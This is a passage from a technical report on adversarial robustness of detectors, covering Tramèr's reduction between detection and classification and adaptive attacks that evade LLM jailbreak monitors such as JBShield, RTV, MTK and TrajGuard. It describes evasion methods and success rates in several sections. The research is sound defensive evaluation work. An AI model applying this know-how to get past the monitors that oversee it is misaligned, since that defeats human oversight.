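Suppose a detector's robust risk with detection is 10% at distance ε. Tramèr's construction gives a plain classifier whose robust risk at ε/2 is at most 10%, and which makes no more mistakes on unaltered inputs than the detector does. Given an input x̂, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
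3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an ordinary input x on which the detector is robust at ε, and let the attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is sure to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

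d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector must label x′ as y too. The classifier is therefore right on every input where the detector was robust, and its robust risk can't be higher.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with all ordinary inputs of class A at 0 and all those of class B at 10. A detector labels everything below 2 as A and everything above 8 as B, and rejects the rest. An attacker who can move an input by up to 8 can get from 0 to 8 or from 10 to 2. The detector rejects both points, so it is robust at ε = 8.

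The attacker moves a point labeled A from 0 to 4. The detector rejects it, so the new classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only points there that the detector accepts are below 2, so the classifier correctly answers A. If the attacker could move the point to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and might return a point above 8, which has the wrong label.

A plain classifier cannot withstand moves of 5 from both classes, because it must give the midpoint one of the two labels. A detector can reject the midpoint, and can withstand moves that nearly reach the other class. Those moves are almost twice as long, which explains the factor of two.

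Error-correcting codes can also detect more errors than they can correct. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times over a noisy line, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver gets a mixed string such as 011 and knows there was an error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest valid string, 111, which is right only if noise flipped a single bit. In Tramèr's analogy, ordinary inputs are the valid strings and the attack is the noise.

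### The converse costs clean accuracy

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector takes the classifier's label for x̂, searches within ε/2 for any input that the classifier labels differently, and rejects x̂ if it finds one. Suppose the detector accepted an attack x̂ on x with a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust on x.

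This detector rejects ordinary inputs that lie close to a boundary. On the line, if a classifier divides the classes at 5 and ε/2 = 4, the detector built from it rejects everything between 1 and 9, including an ordinary A at 2 that the classifier would label correctly. In general, the detector's accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

That can be a large drop. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench*, a survey by Bunzel (2026), labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 75.3% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The converse would turn it into a detector with a robust accuracy of 75.3% at 16/255, but the detector would also reject some unaltered photographs that the classifier labels correctly, about 18% of all unaltered photographs.

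In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built a computationally practical version that uses gradient descent to look for a nearby image with a different label. They limited the search to a distance of about 1.4/255 so that it would reject only about 5% of the ordinary images that the classifier gets right. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their method had a robust accuracy with detection of 57%, compared with 50% for similar classifiers that rejected images when their confidence was low. At 16/255 it reached 22% at best, so the improvement fell far short of doubling the distance.

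They also object to letting a detector reject altered inputs without penalty. One earlier detector for handwritten digits had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%, but for 99.3% of test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 2% of its range. A monitor with this flaw might block a harmless request because of a typo.

The converse has had one constructive use. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combined rejection with early access to the unlabelled test images. They reached 73.9% at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they knew of. A live monitor doesn't get that access because it has to judge each request as it arrives.

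### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to check published claims. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is hard to judge by itself, but the theorem implies that a classifier without detection would then exist with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best such classifier known at the time had about 79%.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors whose designers had reported enough figures. If the designers gave no robust accuracy, the sum of the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate is an upper bound on the robust risk. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of at most 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10. These imply a robust risk of at most 44%, or a robust accuracy of at least 56%.

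The table covers that detector and four discussed earlier, all on CIFAR-10. Distances written as fractions of 255 are the largest change to any pixel, and the rest are straight-line distances.

| Detector | Distance | Robust accuracy implied by reported figures | Best classifier then known, at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
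| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Generative classifiers | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| "The Odds are Odd" | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported figures implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time, often by a wide margin. The exceptions were "The Odds are Odd" and a detector for larger photographs. The Mahalanobis figure implies 81% accuracy under attack at 10/255, which is still higher than the 75.3% that the best classifier in Bunzel's survey reaches against the weaker attacks at 8/255.

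The comparison is a little unfair to some of the designers. Most had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. The check shows that the figures can't plausibly describe robustness against every attack, but some designers may never have meant to claim such robustness.

Passing the check also proves little. "The Odds are Odd" passed it, even though feature matching had already cut its detection rate to zero at the same distance.

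### Grounds for suspicion

None of this proves that a detector fails. The classifier that the theorem provides has to search the neighbourhood of every input the detector rejects, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently when the detector is a deep network. It is logically possible that the detector works and that this slow classifier is better than any existing one, which would be a breakthrough in robust classification.

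Tramèr thinks a mistaken claim is more likely, because nobody knew how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust. Adversarial training could already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that classifiers lacked data rather than computing power. The theorem's classifier also uses its unlimited computation only after training, which should help it less than using it during training would.

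For certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within the distance succeeds, published results fit the factor of two closely. The best certified classifier scored 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector scored 37% at 8/255. Tramèr concedes that this is weaker evidence, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification by making it possible to check every input in the neighbourhood.

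The premise about computation is less certain now than in 2022. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that letting OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer lowered the success rate of many attacks, often towards zero. This did not hold for misuse requests where the policy was ambiguous, which are the closest to what a harmfulness monitor has to judge. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, found that extra reasoning helps mainly models that are already fairly robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning makes models less robust if the attacker can see it.

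There is also a proof that computation can improve robustness in principle. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs an artificial task on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that computes after seeing the input beats every fixed model with the same training budget. But these results involve longer reasoning or a specially designed task, and they don't make it likely that a simple statistical test on an image network's features could be turned into a classifier more robust than any before it.

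### A monitor with three outputs

A harmfulness probe and an anomaly score together form a detector in Tramèr's sense. If the anomaly score is above its threshold, the detector outputs "anomalous", which corresponds to ⊥. Otherwise it outputs the probe's classification, "harmful" or "benign".

Suppose a developer claims that, for 95% of ordinary requests, the monitor gives the right verdict and no change of up to 10 tokens makes it give the wrong one. If the theorem applies, a system with only two outputs, harmful and harmless, could give the right verdict on the same 95% after any change of up to 5 tokens. Given an anomalous prompt, it would search all prompts within 5 tokens for one that isn't anomalous and return the probe's verdict on that one. Anyone who doubts that such a robust harmfulness classifier is achievable should also doubt the developer's claim.

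If the only concern is a harmful request that passes as benign, the theorem isn't needed. Under an OR rule, the monitor blocks requests it labels "harmful" or "anomalous", so it is already a classifier with two outputs, block and allow. If no change of up to 10 tokens gets a harmful request past it, that classifier resists attacks at the full 10 tokens, with no search and no halving. The halving is needed for correct verdicts on altered *benign* requests, which the three-output monitor may reject without that counting as an error. An anomaly score may well help block more attacks, but labeling a blocked request "anomalous" instead of "harmful" doesn't make it easier to block.

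### How far apart are two prompts?

The theorem needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as edit distance (the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace) does. The proof of the converse needs a midpoint between two prompts, and prompts that differ by one token have none. Tramèr states the converse for any distance, but it can fail for edit distance.

Researchers often certify text defences against only some of the edits that full edit distance counts. In its experiments, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) could certify effectively only against inserted tokens. Insertions alone don't define a suitable distance, because undoing an insertion requires a deletion.

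Labels must also stay the same within the distance, and with text they often don't. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts, pairs safe requests with minimally edited unsafe ones. For example, a request about killing a Python process and one about killing a person differ by only a couple of words. A monitor that labels both correctly can't count as robust at that distance, because robustness would require it to give both the same label. Images have a milder form of the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate from a small human study that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original labels.

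Edit distance also leaves out most real jailbreaks, which can rewrite a request from scratch. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no meaningful limit on how far a jailbreak may change the prompt, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt the attacker started from. They add that "harmful" has no formal definition, so people may disagree even about the correct label y.

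Computation is also an obstacle, because replacing 5 tokens in a 100-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000, gives more than 10³¹ prompts to search. Defences that search nearby prompts keep the set small. The filter in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) erases tokens from a prompt and flags the prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than the erasure limit, one shortened version is the original harmful request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original. The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, and checking many shortened versions of a harmless prompt makes a false alarm more likely. Statistical certificates also take a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs for a set of tests that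 used 50 prompts per configuration.

The search takes little computation, however, if the developer's claim concerns distance between activations. The activations that a Mahalanobis score accepts form a solid ellipsoid, and finding the point in it nearest to a given activation is a routine calculation. The theorem's classifier would move an anomalous activation to that point and apply the probe there. A tester could build this classifier and attack it directly. If it fails on an ordinary activation at ε/2, the original pair is not robust on that activation at ε. This works only if the claim covers every activation within ε, including those that no prompt can produce.

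## When do the constraints conflict in language models?

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but a chatbot user can only choose whole tokens. This makes every constraint harder to meet, and a tester can easily mistake that difficulty for a conflict between constraints. In a true conflict, any input that gets the model to answer also sets off a detector, so a better search would not help.

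### Searching over tokens

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding. Everything after the lookup is smooth, so a tester with white-box access can compute how the loss would change if an embedding moved slightly. But when editing a prompt, the tester can only swap one token for another, whose embedding may be far away.

In a one-dimensional example, the loss is (e − 0.3)² for an embedding e. The current token is at e = 0, and the nearest alternative in the downhill direction is at e = 1. The slope at 0 is −0.6, so the linear estimate from the gradient is that the swap will lower the loss by 0.6. The loss instead rises from 0.09 to 0.49, because the swap jumps over the minimum. An input that could take any value would stop at 0.3.

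Searches over prompts therefore use the gradient only to suggest substitutions. They run the model on a sample of these, keep the best one and repeat. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the best-known method of this kind.

A joint loss makes the token search harder. The orthogonal step described earlier leaves the other goal undisturbed, but it may end at a point that matches no token. Every real substitution changes all the loss terms at once, by amounts the search can't choose. Suppose one substitution in 20 improves any given goal, independently of the others. Then one in 400 improves two goals and one in 8,000 improves three. The search can also accept substitutions that help one goal more than they hurt another, so it doesn't have to find ones that improve every goal, but it will still need many more tries. The search is therefore likely to be slow even when the constraints don't conflict.

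Some laboratory tests avoid the problem by skipping the lookup and feeding the model any embeddings the optimiser finds. An attacker who can download the model could do this, but a chatbot's users can't. If no embeddings can evade a detector, then no prompt can either, but a successful attack with embeddings doesn't show that a prompt would work.

Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost surely don't exactly match the activations that any prompt produces. Even if the steering vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next. Mishra and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep tests that alter a model's internals separate from tests that use prompts.

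### JBShield and its AND rule

The most detailed test of this kind concerns JBShield, a defence that computes two scores from the activation at a prompt's last token. The toxic score measures how far the activation lies along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The jailbreak score does the same for a direction that separates jailbreaks from the plain harmful requests behind them. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores are high, so a plain harmful request can go unflagged despite a high toxic score, but the model should refuse it anyway.

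JBShield's designers reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, including against GCG attacks adapted to the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that they did not describe the loss for that test in detail or release its code. Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack on the same model, Llama-3-8B, succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% of the time in the most successful one. An attempt counted as a success if JBShield did not flag it and a separate judge rated the answer unsafe.

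Those percentages leave out prompts for which the search produced no candidate. If these count as failures, the attack succeeded on 214 of 500 attempts, or 43%. Derya and Sunar also refitted JBShield on different numbers of examples and ran a new attack on each version. Success rates ranged from 44% to 64%, so the weakness was not specific to one calibration.

The AND rule blocks a candidate only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so it let almost every candidate through. In all five configurations, the jailbreak score exceeded its threshold on every candidate, but the toxic score did so on about 1% at most. An OR rule would have blocked them all. That doesn't show that an OR rule would withstand an adaptive attack, because this attack had no reason to lower the jailbreak score.

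In Derya and Sunar's preliminary tests, when the search optimized only for suppressing the model's refusals, JBShield flagged nearly every candidate, and no more than about 6% succeeded. When it optimized only for a lower toxic score, it succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts, the same number as the best combined attack. Lowering the detector's score often stopped the model from refusing, even though the loss had no term for refusal. In these cases the two goals reinforced each other, probably because the toxic score and the model's refusals depend on some of the same features.

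The toxic and jailbreak scores, however, did seem to conflict. Derya and Sunar report that token changes that lowered one tended to raise the other. In three of their four tests aimed at both scores, the shares of candidates that each score flagged add up to about 100%, so almost every candidate must have triggered exactly one of the two. But the search stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged the prompt, which under an AND rule happens once either score drops far enough. These tests therefore don't show whether a longer search would have lowered both.

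### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which builds on the *refusal direction* that Arditi and colleagues found in 13 chat models. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones.

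RTV measures the cosine between this direction and the activation at three layers for each of the last five tokens. This gives a profile of 15 numbers, few enough that a shift of about 4 reaches the threshold in the earlier Gaussian model. Derya and Sunar fitted one mean and covariance to the profiles of 100 harmless prompts and another to those of 100 plainly harmful prompts. They score a prompt by the Mahalanobis distance from its profile to the nearer group, and set the threshold to target a false-positive rate of 5%.

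RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, so it is an activation anomaly score in this report's sense. However, it treats plainly harmful requests as ordinary and relies on the model to refuse them. An attacker therefore has to get past both the anomaly score and the model's refusal.

Derya and Sunar first tested RTV on 100 harmless prompts, 100 harmful prompts and 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield. The AUROC was 0.99. RTV caught all 164 attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and 81% of them at a 1% rate. The paper describes the 164 as all the prompts from the earlier configurations, but those configurations had produced 463 candidates, so it is unclear how the smaller set came about. Most of the signal came from one layer, which caught 97.6% of the attacks by itself.

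That attack was not designed to evade RTV. Derya and Sunar then tested two attacks that were, both with full white-box access to the model and the detector. One succeeded 4% of the time and the other 7%, and both took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The two tests used 200 prompts in total, all on Llama-3-8B. If each used 100, the more successful attack worked on seven, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 3% to 14%.

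An attacker may do better without optimising against RTV. On nine published attacks, with 50 prompts each, RTV detected every prompt from five of them but only 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR. In a PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the harmful request in fluent prose, and the profiles of these prompts are close to those of harmless ones. These figures count only detections, so some of the missed prompts may not have produced a harmful answer. Even so, the 7% comes from one kind of search and does not establish a limit on what attackers can achieve.

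### Does suppressing refusal conflict with a normal profile?

Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between two requirements. They argue that the attacker has to move the activation away from the refusal direction to get an answer, but that a harmless profile requires positive alignment with that direction. If they are right, most harmful requests cannot meet both requirements, no matter how well the attacker searches.

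The problem with this argument is that the model answers harmless prompts. The refusal direction runs from harmless activations to harmful ones, so a harmful prompt that moves away from refusal should move towards the harmless group. The paper's signs are inconsistent. By its definition, harmful prompts should align with the direction more than harmless prompts do, but its plots show positive alignment for harmless prompts and negative alignment for harmful ones. Whichever sign is correct, pursuing either goal initially moves the activations in the same direction.

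The adaptive attack also has a sign problem. One term is meant to pull the profile towards the harmless group, but the printed formula favours profiles further away from it. This may be only a misprint. If the code has the same error, though, the loss was inconsistent in the sense of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, and we can learn little about RTV from the low success rate.

A gap between the two groups could explain the results without any conflict. For example, the profile could be one number, with harmful prompts centred at −3 and harmless ones at +3. RTV accepts anything within 2 of either centre, and the model starts answering at −0.5. A harmful request starts at −3, where RTV accepts it but the model refuses. An attack that stops as soon as the model answers ends at −0.5, in the gap, and RTV flags it. The attack has to continue to +1 to pass RTV. The model still answers there, so the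 constraints are compatible, but meeting both takes a longer search.

The measured profiles fit this picture because the attacks on JBShield ended up between the harmless and harmful groups. The real profile has 15 numbers instead of one, and the attacker must bring them all into a normal combination using whole tokens. That could be very hard even if no two goals are opposed.

Derya and Sunar also point out that every prompt that evaded RTV got past the model's refusal. They conclude that evasion is the bottleneck, which is fair, because about 95% of all attempts suppressed refusal. If a normal profile tended to restore refusal, the model should have refused some of the prompts that evaded RTV. The two attacks produced 11 such prompts, and the model answered all of them. If evasion and refusal were unrelated, the chance of this would be 57% (0.95¹¹). The result is therefore no evidence of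 a conflict, although 11 prompts are too few to rule one out.

The search times are ambiguous too. In the stronger attack, successful attempts took 181 steps on average, compared with 515 for all attempts, most of which used up the budget. Derya and Sunar infer that a few requests naturally resemble harmless ones and that the rest have no solution, but a search that often gets stuck would produce the same pattern.

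Attackers have evaded Mahalanobis scores computed on raw activations, though with continuous inputs. Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand such an attack.

### Other detectors that follow a trajectory

Several other detectors from 2026 track a signal across layers or tokens, because a whole path may be harder to imitate than a single activation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* presents MTK, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) introduces HERALD. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a signal based on the model's uncertainty. *TrajGuard* tracks activations while the model writes its answer.

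| Detector | What it follows | Adaptive test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTV | Alignment with the refusal direction | White-box search over tokens | At most 7% success |
| MTK | How near harmless prompts are, by rank, at each layer | White-box search over tokens, with stand-in losses | At most 19% success |
| HERALD | A harmfulness score at each layer | Harmless padding only | Small to moderate loss of accuracy |
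| Uncertainty trend | Uncertainty about the next token | None | – |
| TrajGuard | Distances to harmless and harmful prompts during the answer | None | – |

MTK has had the most thorough adaptive test of the five. At each layer, it sorts 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless, by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. It flags the new prompt if the sequence of ranks across layers is unusual for a harmless prompt. Ranks change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so the researchers attacked MTK with three stand-in losses based on distances to the reference prompts.

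They also ran adaptive attacks on four earlier detectors. On average, 60% of the attempts on Llama-2-7B and 88% of those on Vicuna-7B both succeeded and escaped detection. For the attack they considered strongest against MTK, the figures were 17% and 13%.

The researchers calculated these figures by multiplying the share of attempts that got a harmful answer by the share that the detector missed. If both are shares of all attempts, the product is correct only when the two outcomes are independent. In one test on MTK, 38% of attempts got a harmful answer and the detector missed 48%. The product is 18%, but the true share of attempts that got a harmful answer and were missed could be anywhere from 0% to 38%.

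The MTK tests also contain the clearest sign of a trade-off. With one of the stand-in losses, raising the weight on evasion from its lowest to its highest setting cut detection from 80% to 29%, but the share of attempts that got a harmful answer also fell, from 62% to 21%. With another, more weight on evasion raised detection from 75% to 100%, while harmful answers fell to zero. The second result is not good evidence of a conflict, because a loss that makes attacks easier to detect when evasion gets more weight is probably a poor stand-in.

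HERALD is a supervised detector, closer to a harmfulness probe. It projects the last token's activation onto a learned harm direction at every layer, which gives a curve across the layers. It then summarises the curve in seven numbers, such as its average and how steadily it rises, and passes them to a small classifier. Mohammad and Bayazıt report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. On their best model, HERALD scored 98.4 out of 100 on a set of jailbreaks, compared with 96.9 for the best of four separate safety classifiers.

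HERALD's classifier combines seven features into one score, so an attacker has to beat only one threshold, and reassuring values of some features can offset a suspicious value of another. This weakens the HERALD paper's argument that the detector is harder to evade because an attacker has to fool several features at once. The last layer's value alone also gives an average F1 of 87.8, compared with 89.3 for all seven features, so the other six add little. In the paper's robustness test, appending up to 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts lowered F1 from 86.3 to 81.5 on another model. The paper acknowledges that a white-box attacker might evade the detector.

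Nikolenko and colleagues measured how uncertain a model's middle layers are about the next token as they read through a prompt. On two of three models, the steadiness of the trend in this uncertainty separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with a mean AUROC of 0.94. With harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the mean was about 0.35 on those two models and 0.44 on the third, worse than guessing. They conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. Since an attacker can restructure a request without changing what it asks for, there is little reason to expect the constraints to conflict here. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

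A conflict is more plausible for TrajGuard because it monitors activations while the model writes its answer. An attacker can disguise a harmful request, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful content in some form. In TrajGuard's experiments, activations often lay near the harmless group at the end of a jailbreak prompt, then drifted towards the harmful group as the model wrote its answer. For most attacks, TrajGuard intervened within about 18 to 33 tokens. Across 12 existing attacks, the average attack success rate against TrajGuard was between 2% and 10%, depending on the model.

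But the answer can also be disguised. Attacks that used ciphers or nested fictional scenes were among the most successful against TrajGuard, with a success rate of 19% on one model. TrajGuard also uses an AND rule. When the distances look suspicious, it has a language model judge the text, and it blocks the answer only if the judge agrees. Without the judge, the false-positive rate rose by 18.4 percentage points. The TrajGuard paper calls a white-box attack that keeps the distances normal an open challenge.

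## What does a failed joint attack prove about a detector?

A successful joint attack proves that the detector can be evaded, because the tester can produce the input that got through. A failed attack means either that no input within the perturbation budget meets every condition, or that one exists and the optimiser missed it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and the failed attack to its proof. They argue that people should be able to reject a weak evaluation without first breaking the defence, just as a mathematician can reject a proof by finding a faulty step without showing that the theorem is false.

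### Searches that missed

Carlini and Wagner nearly had such a faulty proof of their own. As described earlier, their extra-class loss did badly against a detector that switches off random parts of the classifier, a technique called dropout. The detector, by Feinman and colleagues, runs each image through the classifier many times (30 in Carlini and Wagner's tests) and measures how much the class probabilities vary:

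U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities on run r, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of their squares. If half the runs on one image give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.8, 0.2), U is 0.75 − 0.745 = 0.005. If half the runs on a second image give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the threshold at 0.02, the detector accepts the first image and flags the second.

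This detector caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner added it to their loss as an extra class, it still caught 60%. But U is built from probabilities, so its slope changes by orders of magnitude during the search, and no single penalty weight works throughout. A tester who stopped at this attack could have mistaken its failure for evidence that the detector withstands most white-box attacks.

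They therefore removed U from the loss. They fixed several random versions of the network and summed the ordinary logit loss over them, so the search looked for an image that every version would give the target label. Agreement on the label doesn't guarantee a low U. For example, two versions that agree with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) give a U of 0.045, which the detector flags. But the summed loss has usable gradients, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

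The failed attack exaggerated the detector's strength, but the detector did make evasion harder. Mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to noticeable, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten they tested that they did not completely break.

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (Hu et al., 2019) gives a clearer case. Its detector flags an image if random noise changes the class probabilities too much, or if it takes too many gradient steps to change the image's label. To evade the detector, an altered image has to tolerate noise and still lie close to another class.

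The detector's designers attacked it with the four-term loss, which had one term for the wrong label, one for the noise test and two for the step count. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that, without proper weights, the wrong-label term dominated the other three.

Another warning sign in the published results was the gap between two standard losses for producing a wrong label. Their success rates are usually within a few percentage points of each other, but here cross-entropy succeeded 8.5% of the time and a logit loss more than 32%. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that the attack did not normalise the gradient, so its steps became shorter as the gradient shrank. When a classifier is confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller. With a step size of 0.01, a thousand steps at that gradient would move a pixel by at most 0.0001, a thousandth of the budget of 0.1.

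Their replacement attack, which has no joint loss, finds an image that the classifier confidently mislabels, then mixes it with the original and adjusts the proportions until the mixture passes both tests. This cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks. An earlier version tried 1,000 proportions per image and sometimes failed because the right one fell between them. Tramèr and colleagues could find that fault by searching more finely because the attack has only one number to adjust, whereas a failed attack with a four-term loss has many more possible faults.

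### When the remaining robustness looked real

Some of a detector's apparent strength can survive a better attack. In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, a classifier picks a label, and a separate detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier had answered "truck", raising the "ship" detector's score didn't help, because only the "truck" detector could accept the image.

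Tramèr and colleagues aimed both parts of the attack at the same wrong class, tried every wrong class in turn, and kept the best result. At a 5% false-positive rate, this cut the defence's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. In the version without a separate classifier, described earlier, a similar change cut it from 55% to 37%.

Neither figure reached zero, and they thought it unlikely that a better attack would lower them much. They gave four reasons:

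- The defence is simple and has no component likely to spoil the gradients.
- When the designers raised a detector's score with no limit on the changes, recognisable pictures of its class appeared, as happens with other robust models.
- The new attack is also simple, which leaves less room for mistakes and for perturbation waste.
- Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

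The last check is the easiest to run, but it proves little by itself. It shows that the search has converged, which can also happen at the minimum of an inconsistent loss. The recognisable pictures are better evidence, because they show that the detector's gradients lead towards real images of the class. Tramèr and colleagues still describe their conclusion as empirical, since they have no proof that a stronger attack doesn't exist.

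### Testing the attack

Some of these checks can be automated. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six warning signs that a program can look for while an attack runs.

| Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Part of the defence blocks the gradient |
| The loss jumps when the input barely changes | The defence is random or very uneven |
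| The search found a successful input but returned a later, failed one | A bug in the attack |
| The loss was still falling at the end | Too few steps, or steps that are too small |
| The attack beats a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence |
| The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | The search gets stuck |

The researchers checked for these six signs in an evaluation of one of the detectors from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength". The original kind of attack, with 50 steps and no normalisation, left a robust accuracy of 77%, but the loss was still falling on 74% of the images, and the attack failed on eight of ten images even with an unlimited budget. With normalised gradients and 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to 1%. A standard automated attack reduced it to 3% with one loss but only to 68% with another, so running a well-known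 tool is not enough. None of the signs appeared in two evaluations that the researchers considered sound, but they warn that a stronger attack may exist even when all six are absent.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest comparing an attack designed for a defence with one that ignores it, which requires no special software. The designed attack should do much better. Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each image with others before classifying it, had an accuracy of 63% against an attack that ignored it and about 57% against its designers' adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their gradient computation, accuracy fell to 44%, almost the same as the accuracy without the defence.

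If an attack with an unlimited budget fails against an image classifier, the search is at fault, because the attacker could have turned the image into an ordinary photograph of another class, which most detectors would accept. The same failure against a language model doesn't show that the search is at fault, because a successful input may not exist. A harmless request gets past both a harmfulness probe and an anomaly score, but it doesn't produce the forbidden outcome.

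Zimmermann and colleagues solve this problem for image classifiers by planting a solution. They keep the classifier's inner layers and replace its last one. They pick random points around an image, including some that lie at the edge of the perturbation budget and pass the detector, and train the new last layer to give those edge points a different label from the others. The modified system is certain to have a weakness within the budget, and the tester runs the original attack to see whether it finds one. The tester also runs a random search as a baseline, to check that the planted solutions aren't too easy to find.

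An attack could pass this test while ignoring the detector, because the detector may rarely flag anything in the new task. An inverted test therefore plants points that the detector flags and requires the attack to find a flagged point. An attack that properly takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on the original evaluations of 13 defences that they or others had since broken with stronger attacks. Eleven of the evaluations scored below the 95% pass mark. One of the eleven was for a detector by Yang and colleagues that reads a classifier's activations. Their attack targeted only the classifier, so it scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack that added feature matching scored 99% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

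Two flawed evaluations passed the test, one because the planted task was too easy and the other because its designers had run a sound attack with the wrong labels. Four improved attacks failed it even though they had broken the defences. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement for trusting a failed attack.

For a probe paired with an anomaly score, the planted input would have to get past both. A tester could also run the inverted test on each detector separately to check whether the search was ignoring one of them.

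### Two detectors that survived their designers' attacks

In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) defended a handwritten-digit classifier in two ways. Small networks inserted between its layers are meant to remove an attacker's changes. A second classifier, trained differently, then classifies the same image, and the detector flags the image if the two classifiers' probabilities for the chosen digit differ by at least 0.4.

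They attacked the whole system with Carlini and Wagner's extra-class function, and concluded that less than 7% of the altered images fooled both the classifier and the detector. They subtracted the share that the detector caught (63.5%) from the share that fooled the classifier (70.2%). This gives the smallest possible answer, which is correct only if every image the detector caught had also fooled the classifier. The two percentages also come from different versions of the defence. The matching detection rate is 65.7%, so the true share could be from 4.5% to 34%. If the two outcomes were independent, it would be about 24%.

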